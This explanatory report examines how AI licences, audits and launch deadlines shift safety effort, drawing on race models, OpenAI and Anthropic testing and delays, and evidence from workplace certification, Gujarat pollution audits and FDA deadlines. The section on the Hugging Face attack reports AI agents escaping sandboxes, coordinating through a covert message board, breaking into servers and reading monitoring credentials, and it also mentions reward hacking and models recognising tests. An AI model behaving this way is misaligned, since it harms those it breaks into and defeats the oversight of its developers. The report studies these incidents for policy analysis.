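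In the model, companies do not stay safe when a government rewards regulators for each unsafe company they catch. Good tools are assumed to cost a regulator 1, and the reward is assumed to be 1.2. Once a regulator has bought the tools, its companies behave safely, so it catches nobody, earns no reward and loses the 1 it spent. A regulator without tools also catches nobody but loses nothing. Regulators therefore stop investing in tools, and companies go back to being unsafe.

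Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator and taking the money back if it misses an unsafe company. With the same numbers, a good regulator keeps 1.2 and has 0.2 left after paying for its tools. A poor one loses its payment when its companies turn out to be unsafe. Under this scheme, most regulators invest when the risk is serious, though some become complacent after a period of good behaviour, and unsafe companies return. Larger payments would persuade more regulators to invest, but would also lead them to slow down low-risk work.

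The recommendation depends on the government discovering violations that its regulators miss. It would have to find more than five in six of them to make good tools worthwhile with a payment of 1.2, and more than half with a payment of 2. A government that could find that many by itself would already have much of the expertise that private regulators were meant to supply.

### Racing to file first

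If the first approved model takes the market, developers may rush their applications instead of their releases. A reviewer who checked everything would still stop them from cutting corners, but no review covers every useful precaution.

Suppose the reviewer in the example can see only half of a careful developer's work. Skipping the other half saves 0.5, adds 1 to the winner's expected accident losses and lets the developer apply first. A developer that skips it expects to gain 8.5, while a fully careful rival loses 1. Both therefore skip the work the reviewer can't see, so racing still lowers safety effort there. The hurry to file is therefore another cause of the shift in effort from unmeasured to measured safety work.

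The reviewer could reduce this pressure by reviewing applications in batches, for example every six months. If approved developers then had an equal chance of winning the market, filing early within a batch would bring no advantage. Neither developer in the example would gain by skipping the unseen half, and any chance of rejection would make it better to be careful than fast. However, a model finished at the start of the six months would have to wait until the end, even if it were safe and useful.

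### Risks before approval

A licence to sell a model doesn't cover what a developer does with it before selling it. The break-ins that several developers disclosed in 2026 happened during tests, and *Certified Safe* warned that developers might use unapproved models internally. In Gan's model, training a stronger system is dangerous in itself, and he assumes that these advances cause half of the danger. Requiring approval only at release would do little about that half unless it led developers to train more slowly.

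A developer also keeps part of the prize if it can use an unapproved model internally to write code and run experiments for the model's successor. In the licence example, suppose a rejected model is still worth 2 to its developer. A fast developer facing a careful rival then has an expected payoff of 8 − 6q, so the reviewer would have to reject two thirds of fast applications instead of half.

A slow review could make it harder for developers to trust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer gap between developing and releasing an AI system gives a firm more time to race in secret. If a licence added six months to that gap and outsiders saw nothing until approval, firms might stop pacing themselves. Regular reports to the reviewer on internal capabilities could prevent this, if rivals learned enough from them to know that nobody had sped up. The model probably understates the importance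 of such reports, because it assumes that only released systems can cause a disaster.

### Rivals without a licence

A national licence can apply to foreign developers that want to sell in that country, as drug approval does. It has less influence over a developer that can earn enough elsewhere, or whose government mainly wants the model for its own use. In the example, if such a rival could take the whole prize while a careful developer waited for approval, the careful developer would lose 1, so it would do better to be fast or to drop out.

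A licence that delays developers too long could let an unlicensed rival catch up, which limits how demanding the licence can be. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator could promise both a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a delay of no more than 12 months. The 12-month limit comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers stopped. Development at full speed is assumed to take 18 months, so the limit allows 30 months in total.

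In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows if no safety research were done. Bringing it under the cap would take at least 17.2 months even if all computing power went to safety, so the regulator might be able to enforce the cap without letting the rival catch up. But that estimate assumes a rate at which safety research reduces danger, and nobody has measured that rate. If the research were half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, and the regulator would have to accept more risk or let the rival catch up.

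## What happened to safety work when release dates approached?

In the race models, a developer can gain time by cutting precautions. Current and former OpenAI employees say their company has done this, and a member of its testing team agreed that one launch date had shortened the time for testing. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have also held back models or postponed training, in one case the day before a major company event.

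### How a fixed date shortens testing

Developers can run the final tests only once the model is finished, so delays in building it reduce the time left for testing if the launch date is fixed. Suppose a developer plans 16 weeks to build a model and 4 to test it. If building takes 15 per cent longer than planned and the launch date doesn't move, testing loses 2.4 weeks, or 60 per cent of its time.

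| Response to the overrun | Launch | Time to test the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the launch date | Week 20 | 1.6 weeks |
| Split the delay evenly | Week 21.2 | 2.8 weeks |
| Keep the full testing period | Week 22.4 | 4 weeks |

Because building takes four times as long as testing in this plan, each 1 per cent overrun in building removes 4 per cent of the testing time, and a 25 per cent overrun removes all of it.

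A company's average overrun can hide the worst cases. If half of its models finish on time and half overrun by 30 per cent, the average overrun is 15 per cent. Models then get two weeks of testing on average, but half get four weeks and the other half get none.

A developer that wants to keep its release date can still reduce the risks of rushed testing. It can add testers, or test earlier versions while training continues, although later changes may make those results outdated. It can also launch with some features switched off, or launch an older version that has already passed safety tests. OpenAI used or prepared most of these measures for its GPT-4o model.

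### One week for GPT-4o

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new safety framework for catastrophic risks. According to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Sun Journal, testers compressed the evaluations into one week to meet a date set by the company's leaders. Three anonymous people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry. One said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

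OpenAI disputed the criticism but not the timetable. A representative of the team responsible for the tests, also anonymous, said a week had been enough to complete them but the timing had been "squeezed", and that the team was rethinking its approach. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features for more safety work and would allow more time in future.

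The team had expected the problem, and in April it agreed on a fallback plan with the company's leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. To make up for the lack of time, the team also rehearsed the tests and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready when the model arrived, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

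Money could not help OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises the company's leaders. The team had to warn the group that it would have little time to analyse the results. The fallback plan also depended on testers finding a problem within the week. Testers find fewer problems when they run out of time, so a shorter testing period made OpenAI less likely to use the plan.

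This is the best-supported case of a release date compressing safety work, because an OpenAI representative confirmed the main fact. It doesn't show that GPT-4o was dangerous, and the employees who complained had expected it to pass. It also doesn't show that OpenAI did less testing in total than it would have with a later date.

William Saunders, an engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, described a wider pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the GPT-4o launch, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products. Both criticized the company under their own names, but neither said in these remarks how much time testers lost on other models.

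### Days instead of months

A year later, short testing periods seemed to have become routine. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relays a Financial Times report from April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine its most powerful models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. An unnamed current tester called this reckless. Some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that safety was still a priority and pointed to its automated tools and its tests on "near final" versions of models.

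A drop from six months to one week is a 26-fold reduction in calendar time, but GPT-4 may be a poor baseline. It was a big step beyond earlier models, so its testers had to work out what to look for. Later testers could reuse their methods, and many later releases were smaller steps. The comparison doesn't distinguish between minor updates, for which a week may be reasonable, and models with new abilities, for which it may be far too short.

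Rivals' launches appear to influence what OpenAI's staff work on. In December 2025, two weeks after Google released a widely praised model, Sam Altman declared a "code red". Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that a code red means employees should drop lower-priority tasks and focus on one goal, and that the company had declared them before. He didn't say whether those tasks included safety work.

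### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The most serious allegation concerns the months before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees emailed top executives because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models while testing what they could do. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said the company took no additional security measures.

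The reporters saw messages from the exchange, so the allegation rests on more than the memories of two unhappy employees. According to an automatically generated summary published with The New York Times article in The Straits Times, OpenAI's position is that it is committed to safety and to acting promptly on reported problems. That position doesn't address what the executives told the two employees.

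OpenAI also had warnings from its own teams and systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe this sequence, based on the company's technical report:

- In late May, an internal team noticed that models in testing were exploiting a flaw to reach the open internet.
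- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised another alert. Staff traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move around the network. The staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.
- In July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one.
- Agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's own security monitoring tool.

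OpenAI's report concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

### Did the release date cause the attack?

The emails suggest that executives used a release date as a reason to continue testing without more monitoring. They don't show that a later date would have prevented the attack.

The model most responsible for the Hugging Face incident may not have had a release date. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the main driver was a research model for internal use only. However, the evaluations covered several models. WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that some of the agents that compromised OpenAI's own systems belonged to the same family as Astra, then the company's most capable model. A release date for those models could have affected the evaluations.

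More monitoring might not have helped either, because people decided to carry on even after the tool raised the alert on 27 June. Pressure to release on time could have influenced them, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published their reasons.

The attack also had causes that could arise without time pressure. OpenAI ran the models with reduced safeguards, and its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. A less hurried company might have corrected these problems sooner, or might not have noticed them.

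Other developers had similar break-ins without any known link to a launch. Anthropic and a testing company, Irregular, had accidentally left a test system connected to the internet, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. Meta blamed a misconfiguration during tests that Irregular was running, KTVU reports. These cases show that a test can go badly wrong for reasons that look like ordinary error, but deadlines may still have contributed, because people in a hurry make more mistakes of this kind.

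The outside investigation could not settle this question. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, mostly between 7 and 13 July, to understand how the agents had behaved. The emails and the decisions about monitoring came earlier, and the researchers were not studying the managers.

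There is better evidence for the narrower claim that executives cited the release date as a reason for declining safety work employees had requested. This is crowding out even though no existing safety work stopped, because the extra monitoring never began.

### Models that developers held back

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, one day before its annual developer conference (AFP, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Technology companies like to announce new products at such events, so the conference was a natural target date for the release.

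*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that warnings from the company's researchers stopped the release this time. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. A week earlier, OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models until it was confident it had additional safeguards.

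These decisions came under unusual scrutiny. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, more than 15 states were investigating the company over the Hugging Face attack, and AI executives were due at the White House the next day. Another accident would have been very damaging. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI's safety staff could stop a launch in September 2026, but weaker evidence that they could have done so a year earlier.

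Anthropic's longest known delay was with Mythos, a model it held back from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post sceptical of the company, cites Amodei's estimate that this probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In August, Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. By November it had also postponed the general release of some newer models until its systems for detecting misuse improved, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Scripps News reports that Amodei called such delays costly.

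Anthropic postponed its next big training run from November to January, while the model was still far from release. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would use up nearly half of it. But Business Today reports that smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and Anthropic could recover some of the time later if that research finds better training methods.

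Mathur reports that during this period Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The fixes seem to be the many small repairs that Karnofsky feared the company had neglected. The number is weak evidence of how serious the issues were, or of how many Anthropic would have fixed without the delay.

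Outsiders can't easily check that a delay happened. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training begin. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, and a commenter there asks whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of training and would have spent the time refining those models anyway. Another replies that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause.

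Anthropic's stock market filing of 26 October provides a partial check. In it, the company told investors that it had recently chosen to delay training a new model by more than a month. A false statement in the filing would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes the company delayed something.

The same blog objects that Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November. Outsiders can't see that schedule either, so they can't tell whether those launches were on time or late. Still, the releases show that Anthropic was not slowing everything down. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts the company.

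Less is public about Meta. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and Meta's voluntary delay was a useful example for that argument.

### How developers changed their own release gates

A developer that is running late can also change its conditions for release. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework saying it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

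There is a reasonable argument for the clause. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, blocking the same help in OpenAI's model may prevent little harm, and the staff who maintain the block could do more useful work.

The argument is weaker if several developers adopt the same clause. Suppose three developers each block 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and a fourth launches a model that blocks half. The first three could drop to 60 per cent and still be more protective than the fourth. People who would never have switched to the fourth developer's model could then get dangerous help from the one they already use. OpenAI's promise about overall risk should rule this out, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had kept the promise.

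A rival's launch gives OpenAI a commercial reason to hurry, and under the clause the same launch could also give it grounds to relax a safeguard that was delaying its own model. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced any adjustment under the clause so far.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy the pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not expect to pause alone unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning, similar to that of the race models, is that less careful developers may take the lead if a company stops while others are level with it. Removing the pledge weakened the constraint on development, but it may also have made the company's assessments more honest by reducing the incentive that GovAI described.

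Dropping the pledge didn't stop Anthropic from delaying models. It began to hold back Mythos in the same month, and the other delays followed. This could mean that its leaders were willing to be cautious without a rule, or that the company's lead in 2026 was long enough for it to delay models without falling behind. A binding pledge would matter most if that lead disappeared, which is when the new policy requires the least of the company. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but that is a much more extreme condition than lacking a particular safeguard.

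Anthropic has since committed not to use a model that advances the frontier for research that makes future models more capable until 14 days after training it. Because this waiting period starts when training ends, a late project can't shorten it. If a developer following the 20-week plan similarly set a four-week minimum for release testing, a 2.4-week overrun would move the launch to week 22.4 and leave testing intact.

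Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to using a new model for research, not to releasing it, and the rule doesn't require any particular safety work during that time. Safety research with the new model can continue, but Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which research counts as safety. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using much more capable models for research.

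### Stock market listings as milestones

A stock market listing can lead a company to do more safety work or less. New products and rising revenue help to sell shares, so a company has a reason to launch before it lists, but it also has a reason to avoid a public accident in the same months. Both Anthropic and OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for listings in June 2026.

On 12 September, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI's listing would wait until 2027, citing safety concerns, according to WVIA. Within about two weeks, the company had paused training and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. This is consistent with the listing having created pressure to launch, but OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in August, while the listing was still planned, and the September pause followed new incidents.

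Safety may not have been the only reason to wait. Hindustan Times reports that some sceptics saw a financial explanation, since both companies faced rising computing costs while competing for business customers. The state investigations would also have made it a bad time to sell shares in OpenAI. If the sceptics are right, the postponement is weak evidence of how much OpenAI would sacrifice for safety, though it could still have eased some of the pressure on its staff.

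Anthropic listed on 19 November, as planned. It had released two models ten days earlier, which fits the idea that companies launch products before a listing. But Anthropic releases models so often that one might have come out around then anyway.

Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next training run after the listing, but the listing did not cause it. The October filing had already described what appears to be the same delay, so Anthropic must have decided on it while preparing to sell shares. The approaching listing therefore did not prevent the delay, but this was a fairly easy test, because a model due to start training in November could not have earned anything before the listing. Holding back a finished product in early November would have been harder.

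On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised that the company would not bend to business or political pressure, and said the money strengthened its resolve. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts the company's own proceeds at about $79.4 billion, enough to cover about three and a half years of computing at the rate it spent in the second quarter of 2026. A company with that much cash has less need to rush out a product to pay its bills. But Anthropic's quarterly computing costs had quadrupled in a year, and if they kept growing at that pace, the money would last little more than one year.

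Anthropic's share price does not clearly show whether investors punish caution. The shares closed their first day 17 per cent above the offer price of $83 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Five days later they fell below the offer price in early trading. They rose by about 7 per cent on 30 November, when Amodei announced the training delay, but the rise may have had nothing to do with the announcement. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global stock indexes.

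As a listed company, Anthropic will also have to report its results every quarter. If investors come to expect steady growth, the end of each quarter could become another deadline, and delaying a launch into the next quarter would be more visible than when the company was private.

### Complaints, announcements and missing comparisons

Reports of rushed testing come mostly from unhappy employees, while reports of delays come mostly from the companies. People rarely contact journalists to say that tests finished in good time, and companies don't announce that they cut tests short. The number of reports of each kind is therefore weak evidence of how often release dates reduce safety work.

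Most of the employees also spoke anonymously; those who described the GPT-4o tests feared retaliation. Readers can't tell whether the employees knew the whole testing schedule or only their own part of it. They also can't tell whether the same few people spoke to more than one newspaper, so the three reports may have fewer independent witnesses than they appear to.

All three reports of rushed testing are about OpenAI. It may have been in more of a hurry than its rivals, or its employees may have been more willing to talk. Axios' finding that some testers now get days instead of weeks suggests the problem is not limited to OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays another Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that employees feared leaders would put profits before safety. That report is mainly about how hard the newest unreleased models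 are to control, so it adds little about testing time. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

Faster automated testing is a plausible innocent explanation for shorter testing periods. A program can ask a model thousands of questions overnight and score the answers, which might once have taken a team several weeks. If most testing is of this kind, a week in 2025 could cover as much as a month did in 2023. Automation saves less time on work that depends on people, such as trials of whether a model helps a novice in a laboratory, or open-ended searches by experts for problems.

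Automating tests also doesn't shorten the repairs. Suppose that in the 20-week plan, automation lets the developer finish every test in 1.5 weeks, leaving 2.5 weeks to fix the problems they reveal. After the 2.4-week overrun, the developer can still run every test but has only half a working day left for repairs. It could truthfully say that it had cut no tests. To judge that statement, outsiders would need to know when the results arrived and what the developer changed before launch.

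The public record has no comparison group either. To isolate the effect of a date, a researcher would want to compare similar models with fixed and flexible launch dates, but developers don't publish their original schedules or the hours they spend on tests. Accident counts are no substitute, because they depend on how hard a company looks, and a developer that rushed its tests and never reviewed them might report none. Anthropic found its three break-ins after reviewing 141,000 test runs, KTVU reports, while Google disclosed break-ins from May only in September, after the Wall Street Journal inquired.

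## What have certificates and deadlines done to safety in other industries?

Studies of other industries have the comparison groups that the AI record lacks. Workplaces with safety certificates have fewer injuries than similar workplaces, but at least part of the difference predates the certificate. In an Indian experiment, pollution auditors became much more honest when factories stopped choosing and paying them, and the factories then polluted less. The evidence on deadlines is thinner and comes mainly from drug approvals and two inquiries into fatal accidents. These studies mostly measure harm, so they provide little evidence about which safety work people dropped to earn a certificate or meet a deadline.

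### Do safety certificates prevent injuries?

OHSAS 18001, a voluntary standard for managing health and safety at work, may be the closest equivalent to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. Both require a company to have certain procedures but don't set limits on outcomes, such as a maximum number of injuries.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury figures for individual American workplaces. They found that workplaces certified to a safety management standard had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones even before certification. They estimated that certification then reduced total injury and illness cases by 20 per cent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24 per cent.

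To separate the two effects, they matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed over time. Suppose a workplace has 8 injuries the year before certification and 6 the year after, while a similar uncertified workplace goes from 10 to 9. The later figures alone would suggest that certification prevented 3 injuries. But injuries fell by 2 at the certified workplace and by 1 at the other, so comparing the changes suggests that certification prevented 1.

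This method works only if both workplaces would have changed by the same amount without the certificate. A new manager who cares about safety might apply for the certificate and replace the dangerous machines in the same year, and the effect of replacing the machines would then be attributed to the certificate. The injury figures also depend on what employers record, which a certificate can change. Better procedures may lead a company to record more minor injuries, while a company proud of its certificate may be reluctant to log them.

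A Danish study found no such improvement. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety management systems with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not, between 2010 and 2018. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14 per cent lower two years before certification, and it was practically the same, at 15 per cent lower, three years after. The study also found no decrease in reportable accidents overall.

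Dyreborg and colleagues give two possible explanations for the early difference. Safer workplaces may have chosen certification, or workplaces may have become safer while preparing for it. The table shows why a comparison that begins two years before certification can't distinguish between them. It assumes that similar uncertified workplaces have 10 severe accidents throughout.

| Adopting workplace | Five years before | Two years before | Three years after |
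|---|---|---|---|
| Was always safer | 8.6 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| Became safer to get the certificate | 10 | 8.6 | 8.5 |

In the second row, the certificate causes nearly all of the improvement, although little changes after the auditor signs. Two years seems a long time to prepare for a certificate of this kind, so selection probably explains more of the improvement than preparation does. But the possibility that firms improve while preparing matters for AI developers too. If certification shifts staff or money, much of the shift will happen before the award, and a study that measures only from the award date will miss it.

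The Danish result is also consistent with a moderate benefit. A rough calculation from the published margins of error, treating the two periods as independent, gives a change in relative risk between a 17 per cent fall and an 18 per cent rise. The American estimate of 20 per cent lies just outside that range, but it covers all recorded cases, whereas the Danish figure covers only severe accidents. Certification might reduce minor injuries, or the recording of them, but have little effect on serious ones.

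Neither study supports the idea that certification makes workplaces more dangerous on balance. Injuries reflect all of a company's safety work, including the kind no auditor sees. If the paperwork had displaced a lot of valuable work on the factory floor without adding anything useful, injuries should have risen. Certification could still have displaced some of that work, as long as its benefits made up for the loss.

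### Certificates and the rest of the business

A certificate might also pay for itself, which would reduce safety teams' need to take staff from other work. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) studied 211 manufacturers listed on American stock markets. After certification, they did better than expected on safety, sales growth, labour productivity and profitability. The gains were larger where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, meaning that trouble at one stage quickly spreads to the next.

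AI development is complex and tightly coupled in several respects, so this result could be encouraging. But companies often seek certificates when they are already expanding or improving their management, and listed manufacturers have more money for compliance than most firms. Better sales after certification may result from the same good management that led to the certificate.

A certificate that has little to do with safety is a better test of whether certification crowds out safety work, because the work it requires offers no direct protection to make up for whatever it displaces. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, followed nearly 1,000 Californian companies and compared those that adopted ISO 9001, a quality management standard, with a matched group. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly relative to the matched group's, but should have risen if the certification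 work had drawn attention away from safety.

Total injury costs did not fall, so the injuries that were avoided may have been inexpensive ones. Adopters were also far less likely to go out of business, and the survivors' sales, payrolls and employment grew faster than those of matched companies. A growing company can hire people to prepare for an audit. An AI developer can hire too, but it may not be able to buy enough chips or find enough researchers who understand how a model might deceive its testers.

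In all of these studies the companies chose whether to be certified, and matching can adjust only for differences the researchers can see. Government inspections allow a better comparison because California's workplace regulator picks some of its targets at random, so safer companies can't skew the results by volunteering. ISHN's *Study* (2012), a trade magazine's account of research by Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson, reports that these random inspections reduced injury claims by 9.4 per cent.

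Unlike a company seeking a certificate, an inspected company doesn't know when the inspector will come, can't hire a more lenient one and faces a fine for violations. These differences may explain the effect of inspections, so the 9.4 per cent figure is evidence for outside checks with penalties but only weak evidence for a voluntary certificate that a company buys.

### Few injuries before an explosion

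Injury rates measure common accidents well but are a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken its falling injury rate for a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires, explosions and leaks. Preventing slips on a staircase has little in common with keeping a tower from overflowing with flammable liquid.

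BP's case shows the division between measured and unmeasured safety work in a physical industry. BP could see its injury rate every month and reward managers for lowering it, while neglected equipment gave no comparable signal until it failed. The Baker panel studied one company after a disaster, so it could not establish how common this mistake is. But its findings do limit what we can infer about AI from the OHSAS studies, because a 20 per cent fall in recorded injuries would be compatible with no change, or even an increase, in the risk of an accident that happens once in 30 years. AI safety researchers worry most about harms that are similarly rare.

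### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must submit an environmental audit every year. The plants hire and pay the auditors, as AI developers would under most of the current schemes. In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

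Under the existing rules, auditors needed degrees in relevant subjects, could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their certification for false reports. Yet plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480 at the time) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

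To check the reports, the researchers had engineering colleges measure the same pollutants at the same places, without warning. Auditors in the ordinary system had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

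The experiment made four changes for the other plants:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the measurements.
- Engineering colleges checked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

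Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come just from attracting better auditors.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audit visits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new audits (a standard deviation measures how spread out the readings are). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group enlarge the estimate. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the reduction shrank to about 0.11, although they give reasons to think the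 high readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the drop in pollution, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once as a penalty. Honest auditing probably reduced pollution because it gave accurate information to an authority that was prepared to use it. Under the voluntary White House Accord, no authority would act on the results of an honest audit.

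The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the treated plants got all of them together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the pay helped, but this compares two periods, not randomly assigned groups of plants. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Randomly assigning auditors would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of an honest audit, and occasional checks would do little if auditors still won customers by being lenient. So California could get a much smaller improvement than Gujarat did if it assigned auditors to AI developers, as its November report suggested, but left out the fees and the checks.

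Honest audits also cost more. The fee was nearly double what plants had been paying, and the researchers estimate that travel, sampling and laboratory work would use up the whole increase on average. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be the extra chips and staff time a strict assessor needs. The researchers did not track whether plants cut other environmental or safety work to pay for cleaner water.

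Rechecking an auditor is also easier for pollution than for AI. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and compare the two readings. A second evaluator could expose invented or careless results by repeating some of the tests on an AI model, but both evaluators could miss a dangerous ability that neither had thought to test. Gujarat's plants knew in advance when the auditor would visit and could run their filters that day, so the later checks were unannounced. AI models that recognise tests present a similar problem, but testing them unannounced isn't enough to solve it.

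### Deadlines for drug reviewers

The most cited statistical evidence on deadlines concerns the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees, and in return the agency aims to decide most applications within a set time, such as six months for a priority drug and ten or twelve months for others. The FDA can still reject an application or ask for more evidence at the deadline, but missing too many deadlines would cause trouble with Congress, which has to renew the fees.

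Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals bunched in the weeks before review deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before their deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons (odds ratio 5.5) and to receive a severe new warning (odds ratio 4.4). If 2 per cent of other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10 per cent of drugs approved just before their deadline were withdrawn.

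Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very uncertain, and moving a handful of drugs from one group to the other can change the result. The margin of error for the 5.5 runs from 1.3 to 27.8, or from under 3 to about 36 per cent in the same example.

In a letter to the journal, FDA officials disputed how the study had classified some drugs and said that their own data showed no significant difference. The authors corrected their data and replied that the association between deadlines and later safety problems remained. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this happens because deadlines interfere with discussion late in a review.

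The same pattern could appear even if reviewers didn't rush. They may approve the obviously safe drugs early and spend the whole period on the doubtful ones, so more of the doubtful ones are approved near the deadline. Drugs approved just after a deadline are presumably at least as difficult to review, so if they turn out safer than the ones approved just before, difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap.

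Studying informal deadlines avoids part of this problem, since how hard a drug is to assess has no obvious connection with the calendar. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that regulators in several countries approve more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays. Drugs approved in these surges later had more reported adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. Cohen, Gurun and Li think regulators rush to finish pending reviews. But companies also time their applications, and reports of side effects depend on how many patients take a drug and how carefully doctors watch them. Even so, the result makes it harder to dismiss the earlier findings as a quirk of one disputed dataset.

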